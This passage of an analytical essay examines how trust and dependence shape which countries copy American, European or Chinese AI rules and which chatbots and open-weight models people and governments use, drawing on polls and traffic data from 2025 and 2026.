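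The evidence of American pressure is clearer in disputes over other digital rules. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on digital services, which fell mainly on large American companies, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canadians had little trust in the United States by then, but their country sent about three-quarters of its exports there.

Brazil, which sends only about an eighth of its exports to the United States, has been harder to pressure. In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into its trade practices, including digital ones. On 3 December 2026 the Chamber of Deputies nevertheless passed a bill that would let the competition authority impose special obligations on large digital platforms. The Chamber rejected an amendment that would have protected companies until they had lost a final antitrust case, according to its *Câmara conclui votação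 do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. The government cited Germany, Japan and Britain as models. The bill still has to pass the Senate, but so far the two cases suggest that dependence on American trade is a better predictor than trust of which states give way.

### Looking for Chinese influence

China has detailed AI rules that other governments could copy. They govern what data companies may use to train a model, what content it may generate, and what registration and review companies must complete before offering it to the public. Wong and Fedasiuk worry that these rules and standards will spread along with cheap Chinese models and raise costs for American companies. Their argument is plausible but mostly a prediction.

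The evidence for European influence on Vietnam includes similar categories, the order in which the laws appeared, and lawyers' accounts tracing the concepts to Europe. Claims of Chinese influence should meet the same standard. Vietnam is the obvious place to look for it, because its bans on content that threatens public order and its requirement to notify a ministry before launch both resemble Chinese rules. But Vietnam's cybersecurity law already punished anti-state content, and one-party states with similar worries may write similar rules independently. Vietnamese officials might also prefer not to acknowledge a Chinese source, given the two countries' dispute in the South China Sea. The resemblance suggests Chinese influence, but the evidence is less direct than the evidence for European influence.

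China is also trying to spread its methods for testing models. At the ITU's summit in July 2026, a Chinese government research institute launched an initiative that invites organisations around the world to share benchmarks and testing capacity. The institute's own safety benchmark covers "sensitive politics", including questions about territorial sovereignty. A Philippine or Indian agency could hardly adopt that part without accepting China's positions on its own country's borders, though it might be willing to use the rest. The initiative won't be comparable to NIST's guidance, which the network of institutes uses, until foreign governments start testing models with Chinese methods.

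Chinese officials also borrow from abroad. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants noted that Chinese AI law now uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from international scientific reports on AI safety. China could adopt these categories without trusting the governments that support the reports.

### Why states borrow

Public trust explains little about whose AI laws governments copy. Brazilians and South Koreans trusted the United States more than the EU to regulate AI in 2025, yet Brazil's Senate had just passed a European-style bill, and South Korea's law mainly follows the European model, with a threshold taken from the United States. The Japanese trusted the two about equally, and their government imitated neither. Three countries are too few to rule out an influence, but governments clearly can copy EU law even when their publics trust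 the United States more.

Access to the European market is a weaker reason to copy the EU AI Act than it seems, because exporters must obey the Act whatever the law at home says. A similar law at home may save them some work, but it doesn't give them more access. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues consulted said that Switzerland has done little to regulate AI itself partly because Swiss companies must already follow the Act when they sell in the EU.

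Legal tradition fits the pattern rather better. South Korea, Brazil and Vietnam, like most EU countries, have civil-law systems, which often favour one comprehensive statute. Britain and Australia, which have common-law systems, spread their rules over many pieces of guidance. Schwab and colleagues found sixteen relevant texts in Britain, only two of them binding law. But Japan, also a civil-law country, chose a light law, and Kenya, a common-law country, is considering a bill with demanding duties for AI providers.

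Timing probably matters most. When these countries began writing their laws, the EU had a complete draft or a finished act they could adapt, and the US Congress had passed nothing comparable. When Asian agencies wanted a practical guide to managing risk, NIST had one ready. A state that borrowed from both was not necessarily balancing the two powers or judging how far to trust them.

A state needs more trust to accept foreign test results than to copy a foreign law or standard. Regulators still seldom have to decide whose results to accept, because outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied legally requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models.

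## Which AI systems people and governments use

People in most countries still use American chatbots, including many who say they don't trust them. Distrust should matter more when choosing a foreign AI service than when copying a foreign law, because users depend on the service's supplier every day, while a government can copy a law without depending on the country that wrote it. Chinese models have made their largest gains among software developers, who have reasons other than distrust to want cheap models.

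### Three polls about trust

In June 2026 the London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that clear majorities in 11 of the countries thought China was ahead of the United States in AI. That may be an overstatement, because the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the share in Canada, Britain and France only as at least 40 percent. Among Americans, 51 percent thought their own country was ahead and 24 percent thought China was.

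Respondents trusted models from their own country most. The consultancy also calculated net trust in foreign models, the share of people who trust a country's models minus the share who distrust them. It was +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China. Japan scored highest even though no Japanese chatbot is among the world's most visited, so many respondents may have been rating countries instead of products.

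Nineteen percent of non-Americans said they did not trust American models, but most of this group still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Distrust may still affect use, since people who trust the models could use them more often or share more information with them. To measure that effect, we would need to know how many of the people who trust the models use them.

The European Pulse, a poll by Cluster17 for POLITICO and the consultancy beBartlet, found far more distrust. In six EU countries, 84 percent of respondents did not trust American technology companies with their personal data, and 93 percent did not trust Chinese ones (TechCentral.ie's *Europeans distrust American and Chinese tech companies over their handling of data* (2026)). Only 51 percent trusted European companies. But more respondents called the United States a threat to Europe (36 percent) than said the same of China (29 percent)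 (bne IntelliNews' *Europeans fear Washington more than Beijing for the first time, Politico reports* (2026)). Some Europeans evidently see the United States as a bigger threat than China but would still rather give their data to an American company than a Chinese one.

Morning Consult, an American polling company, asks people whether they trust a brand to do the right thing. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the changes in this trust between April 2025 and April 2026 for 15 countries. Trust in Google's Gemini rose in all of them, and trust in ChatGPT rose in 12, including Sweden, France and Germany. The exceptions were Australia, Canada and the United States. Canadians may have trusted ChatGPT less because of Trump, but Americans also trusted it less, so Canadians could just have been becoming more negative about AI.

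### Why the polls disagree

In the European Pulse, 91 percent of German respondents distrusted American companies with their data, yet ChatGPT's net trust in Germany was +21.8 in Morning Consult's tracking. Both polls took place in spring 2026, so the difference probably comes mostly from the questions. The European Pulse question was about American technology companies in general and raised the sensitive subject of data. Morning Consult asked about one product, without mentioning data, and let people say they had no opinion.

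Net trust is the share of people who trust a system minus the share who distrust it, so it leaves out people with no opinion. In the United States, 38 percent of adults trusted Gemini, 15 percent distrusted it and 47 percent had no opinion, so its net trust was +23 even though most adults did not say they trusted it.

The choice of countries explains more of the gap between the European Pulse and Public First results. Public First included India and Nigeria. ChatGPT's net trust is 72.5 in India and 80.4 in Nigeria, but it averages about 20 across the ten European countries that Morning Consult tracks.

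Two YouGov polls in 2026 got apparently opposite results on whether Europeans want to replace American digital services. In March, just over 60 percent of people polled in France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland thought replacing them with European ones was a good idea (Scott 2026, *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds*). In April, YouGov asked people in the same countries to assume that all providers followed EU rules. Between 52 and 67 percent said Europeans should be free to choose any provider, and only 21 to 29 percent would limit them to companies based in the EU. BSA (2026), the software industry group that commissioned the April questions, concluded that consumers don't judge providers by where they are based. But someone can want European alternatives without wanting to forbid the others, and the assumption about EU rules removed one of the main reasons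 to worry.

### Trust and visits compared

The best recent figures on chatbot use by country come from Similarweb, which estimates website visits. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses its estimates for the seven most visited general chatbots, six American and one Chinese, DeepSeek. The table shows DeepSeek's share of these visits alongside trust in ChatGPT and the 2025 figures on whom people trusted to regulate AI.

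| Country | Trust the US on AI | Trust China on AI | Net trust in ChatGPT | DeepSeek's share of visits, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 64% | 27% | +72.5 | 1.1% |
| South Korea | 58% | 21% | +47.1 | 0.4% |
| Indonesia | 54% | 64% | +54.8 | 2.2% |
| Japan | 41% | 7% | +21.0 | 0.1% |
| Canada | 33% | 17% | +3.0 | 1.1% |
| Germany | 33% | 23% | +21.8 | 1.9% |
| Mexico | 24% | 38% | +47.8 | 2.6% |
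| Turkey | 23% | 32% | +38.9 | 1.0% |

American chatbots received at least 97 percent of these visits in all eight countries. Turks use them about as exclusively as Indians do, even though few Turks trust the United States to regulate AI. DeepSeek's share tends to be higher where more people trust China (a correlation of about 0.7). Its correlation with trust in the United States is weaker, at about −0.3. Eight countries are too few to prove much, and DeepSeek's share varies by only 2.5 percentage points among them. The figures exclude phone apps and other Chinese chatbots, such as Doubao and Qwen, so they somewhat understate the use of Chinese AI.

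Canada has the lowest net trust in ChatGPT of the 28 countries that Morning Consult tracks. But 37.3 percent of working-age Canadians used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 31.3 percent of Americans, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). In Denmark, the share rose from 28.7 to 31.2 percent between late 2025 and early 2026, when Danes were worried about Greenland. Microsoft estimates these figures from activity on its own products. The figures include AI from any country, so some Danes could have moved to a non-American chatbot.

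DeepSeek has a much larger market share where American services are hard to get. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated its share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, and found that Africans used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. It is also the default chatbot on some Huawei phones, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). DeepSeek's popularity in countries such as Cuba may therefore reflect limited access to American chatbots rather than distrust of the United States.

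Elsewhere, DeepSeek's success has mostly faded. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) tracked visits to chatbots from 135 countries in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study for the research organisation RAND. Chinese chatbots' share of visits rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, then fell to about 6 percent by August. In October 2026, DeepSeek had 3.5 percent of visits to the seven chatbots that Momentic counts. Its visits had grown by 5 percent in a year, compared with 27 percent for the seven combined.

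### Visits after the June cut-off

The same data allow a rough check on whether the June 2026 order, which cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, drove foreigners away. Momentic gives growth in visits from July to October for the United States and the world, from which we can work out growth abroad. For Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, the figures are:

| | July 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
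|---|---|---|---|
| World | about 969 million | 1,250 million | 29% |
| United States | about 233 million | 287 million | 23% |
| Rest of the world | about 736 million | 963 million | 31% |

Visits to Claude grew faster abroad than in the United States, the opposite of what we would expect if foreigners were leaving. Visits to ChatGPT, which the order did not affect, grew by 26 percent in the United States and only about 8 percent abroad. American students returning to school may account for some of that difference. Switching to DeepSeek does not explain it, because ChatGPT would have needed about 800 million more foreign visits in October to match its American growth rate, and DeepSeek gained only about 28 million visits worldwide.

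These are mostly visits by people who can leave at any time and lose little if a service stops. A hospital or bank planning a replacement would not show up in them.

### Downloads, copies and marketplaces

Counts of website visits also leave out people who run open-weight models on their own machines. Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, and developers share and modify them on Hugging Face, an American website. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives there by March 2026, more than any other model family. A derivative is a modified version, such as one that a law firm has trained further on contracts. Making one takes some work, so derivatives are better evidence of interest than downloads, but many are experiments that nobody uses.

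Download counts can understate or overstate how much people use a model. One company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while another company's automated test may download the same file every night. App downloads can also overstate use, because people install apps and forget about them. By June 2025, people had downloaded DeepSeek's app about a tenth as often as ChatGPT's and Gemini's combined, according to figures from the analytics company Sensor Tower that Wang and Siler-Evans cite.

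Model marketplaces record which models developers actually use. OpenRouter lets a developer send requests to many companies' models and pay for each token, a small piece of text. Chinese models processed about 16 percent of its tokens in August 2025. They overtook American models in February 2026 and later reached more than four times the American volume, according to the consultancy Sinolytics. In one week of March 2026, the four most used models were all Chinese, led by one from the phone maker Xiaomi (Lv (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*).

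That lead is real but easy to exaggerate. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so their tokens don't pass through OpenRouter, and free offers helped to raise its weekly volume by about 150 percent at one point. Tokens are also a poor guide to money. Sinolytics compares a DeepSeek model at $0.28 per million tokens of output with an Anthropic model at $25. If all Chinese and American tokens cost those amounts, and developers used four times as many Chinese ones, the Chinese share of spending would be

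(4 × 0.28) / (4 × 0.28 + 25) ≈ 4 percent

The true share must be higher, because these are extreme prices, but it could still be well below half.

Statcounter (2026) counts clicks from chatbots to other websites. In March 2026, only 0.02 percent of these clicks came from DeepSeek, although it had over 3 percent of visits to the seven chatbots at the time. More than half of DeepSeek's visits come from China and Russia, so its users may mostly click on websites that Statcounter doesn't cover well.

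### Price, language, quality and distrust

Price is the best explanation for the Chinese lead on OpenRouter. In July 2025 Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese models cost developers between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones. A developer who processes millions of documents notices that difference. Wang and Siler-Evans doubted that it affected ordinary users, since about 98 percent of ChatGPT's users paid nothing.

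The price gap between American and Chinese models may be closing. In October 2026 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Momentic. That is less than twice the price of the DeepSeek model in Sinolytics' comparison. If price drew developers to Chinese models, American ones should regain some of their share after cuts like this. Distrust will be a more plausible explanation if developers stay with Chinese models even when American ones are as good and as cheap.

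Language seems to affect whether people use AI more than whose AI they use. Microsoft reports that GPT-3.5 scored 16 on South Korea's university entrance exam, while GPT-5 scored 100. South Koreans took up AI quickly as the models improved, and their country became the second-largest market for paid ChatGPT subscriptions. Chinese models have largely caught up in the number of languages they support, so language no longer gives people much reason to avoid them, though it rarely leads people outside China to prefer them.

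Wang and Siler-Evans think quality was probably the main obstacle for Chinese models before 2025. Once R1 was good enough, Chinese chatbots gained share in all 135 countries. They gained more in poorer countries, but income per person explains only about 6 percent of the variation (a correlation of −0.25). The link with income held after controlling for how free each country was, but this does not control for relations with the United States, and the gains were also large in countries with close ties to China.

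Some former American officials expected distrust to matter more after the June order. Axios quotes Saif Khan, who advised the commerce secretary on technology, as saying that much of the world would probably prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". He may be right, but Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter four months before the order, so the order can't explain that change.

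Distrust of China has not stopped the growth in use of Chinese AI either. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* argues that censorship hasn't stopped it. One reason may be that a company can run Alibaba's Qwen on its own machines without sending Alibaba any data. Ninety-eight percent of Germans distrust Chinese companies with their data, but they have much less to fear from a Munich hospital that uses Qwen this way than from one that uses a Chinese website.

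### What open weights protect against

A government can order the supplier of a hosted model to stop serving foreign users. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, a Chinese, French or American supplier cannot shut it off. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share it. American companies also publish open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3. A ministry that worries about a cut-off would therefore be safer running Llama on its own machines than using a chatbot hosted in China or even in a friendly European country.

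This protection applies only to developers who run the model themselves. A developer who reaches a Chinese model through OpenRouter relies on an American marketplace and on whoever hosts the model, and either could cut off the service. The Chinese lead on OpenRouter is therefore poor evidence that developers are protecting themselves from the US government.

Running a model locally also leaves several other risks. The chips may come from Nvidia, and the US government can refuse to license replacements, though it can't easily take back chips that a ministry has already installed. The ministry needs its own staff to fix faults and block misuse. The model may have been trained to avoid certain subjects or contain a hidden weakness, and downloading it removes neither. Having the weights lets a ministry test the model as much as it likes, but they are billions of numbers that nobody can read the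 way a programmer reads code. Suspicion of hidden weaknesses is mutual. Sinolytics reports that China's industry ministry accused Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, of containing a "backdoor".

Finally, the ministry may be unable to get newer models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* warns that the Chinese government might not keep supporting open-weight models. The government has already considered limiting foreign access to some of the best ones. The ministry would keep the model it had, but that model would fall further behind each year. This gradual decline would be much easier to plan for than the sudden loss of a service.

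### Governments as regulators

Australia, Germany and the United States have tried to limit the use of DeepSeek over alleged security risks, according to ClickOrlando. DeepSeek's share of visits is 0.8 percent in Australia, 1.9 percent in Germany and 1.0 percent in the United States. The restrictions don't seem to be the main reason its share is small, since it is about the same in Britain (1.0 percent) and lower in Japan (0.1 percent).

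A restriction on the DeepSeek app mainly stops people from sending data to China. It does less to limit use of DeepSeek's open-weight models, which agencies and companies can run without the app. A government that wanted to keep out Chinese AI altogether would have to inspect the software inside other products, which may use a Chinese model without the buyer knowing.

### Governments as buyers

European governments have announced many replacements for American software but have completed few of the large ones. The table shows how far some have progressed.

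| Programme | Stage |
|---|---|
| French replacement for Zoom and Microsoft Teams in government | Announced in January 2026, due by 2027 |
| French domestic intelligence's move from Palantir to ChapsVision | Announced in June 2026 |
| Mistral's chatbot for French civil servants | Partnership announced in April 2026 |
| Danish fund to reduce dependence on large technology companies | 80 million kroner allocated for 2026 to 2029 |
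| EU limits on foreign suppliers in public contracts | Draft law |

The Danish sum is about 3 kroner per person a year, which is too little to replace much. The EU's draft law could matter more. Trindade Pereira (2026) reports in *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds* that the law's strictest tier would in practice reserve public contracts for European suppliers in the most sensitive fields, including health and defence. Under that tier, a hospital would have to leave its American supplier regardless of quality or price, so its purchase would show the government's distrust rather than its own.

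In a YouGov poll, 89 percent of French voters said they had heard little or nothing about their government's plan to replace Zoom and Teams, so voters probably didn't push for it. This is weak evidence that distrust can matter even on issues the public doesn't follow closely. But the French government has long wanted to support French technology companies, which could explain the plan even without distrust.

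A national AI programme may increase the use of foreign models without producing a national one. South Korea's government set up a national AI committee in September 2025 and planned new science schools, and Microsoft lists the government's policies among the reasons for the country's surge in AI use. Much of that surge was in the use of ChatGPT. A government can also build its own model by further training a foreign open-weight one, as thousands of developers have done with Qwen. It then controls the model it runs but still depends on the foreign lab for the next version.

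### The American export programme

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete AI systems. Groups of American companies propose packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications, and the government helps promote and finance the ones it selects. The programme is partly meant to compete with China, which can supply equipment and models together. For a country with few engineers, a package is also much simpler than choosing each part.

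However, the package raises C, the cost of a cut-off in the health ministry's calculation. A ministry that buys only an American model can replace it with another model on the same machines, but one that buys everything from the United States may have to replace the chips and applications too. A distrustful buyer should therefore ask for a lower price or insist on being able to run other models. Axios reports that Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, said on a panel that the order on Anthropic had left the whole industry "kind of frozen in place", which probably made such packages harder to sell.

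Official promotion probably does little to change which AI systems ordinary people use. Wang and Siler-Evans found that China began AI diplomacy earlier than the United States and with more countries. They doubted that embassies' work affected most users' choices, but thought it could matter more for deals with governments and large companies. Systems that American companies deliver and customers keep using are therefore better evidence of the programme's success than signed agreements or planned data centres, such as the one at Ekibastuz.

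### Whether trust becomes sales for Mistral

If distrust of the United States changes what Europeans buy, Mistral should be one of the main beneficiaries. It is a French company that offers a chatbot, and it has already made agreements with the French government and armed forces. In a Eurobarometer survey that Trindade Pereira describes, 76 percent of Danes and 73 percent of Swedes were willing to switch to an EU-based digital provider even if it cost more, but only 35 percent of Estonians were.

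Consumers have not adopted chatbots from outside the United States and China on any large scale. Wang and Siler-Evans found that these chatbots received 0.15 percent of chatbot visits worldwide. Mistral's chatbot is not among the seven on Momentic's October 2026 list, which includes general chatbots with more than about 50 million visits a month. That threshold is less than 0.5 percent of the seven chatbots' combined visits. Mistral's share could be larger in France than worldwide, but in September ChatGPT alone had 62.5 percent of French visits to the seven.

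Mistral may do better with businesses, for which a cut-off would be more costly. BCG's *How AI Sovereignty Is Reshaping Europe's Technology Strategy*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, found that European companies broadly agreed that sovereignty mattered, but it described the overall picture as fragmented. A company can also get much of the sovereignty it wants by running a free Chinese model on a European server, so Mistral has to offer more than protection from the White House, such as better support or freedom from Chinese censorship.

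French public contracts with Mistral are a poor test of trust, because the French government would have reasons to buy from a French company even if it fully trusted the United States. Sales in Denmark and Estonia would be a better test. Neither country has a stake in French industrial policy, and Danes are about twice as likely as Estonians to say they would pay more for a European provider. If Danish companies and agencies buy much more from Mistral than Estonian ones of similar size do, at the same prices, then the preference Danes report in polls probably affects what they buy.
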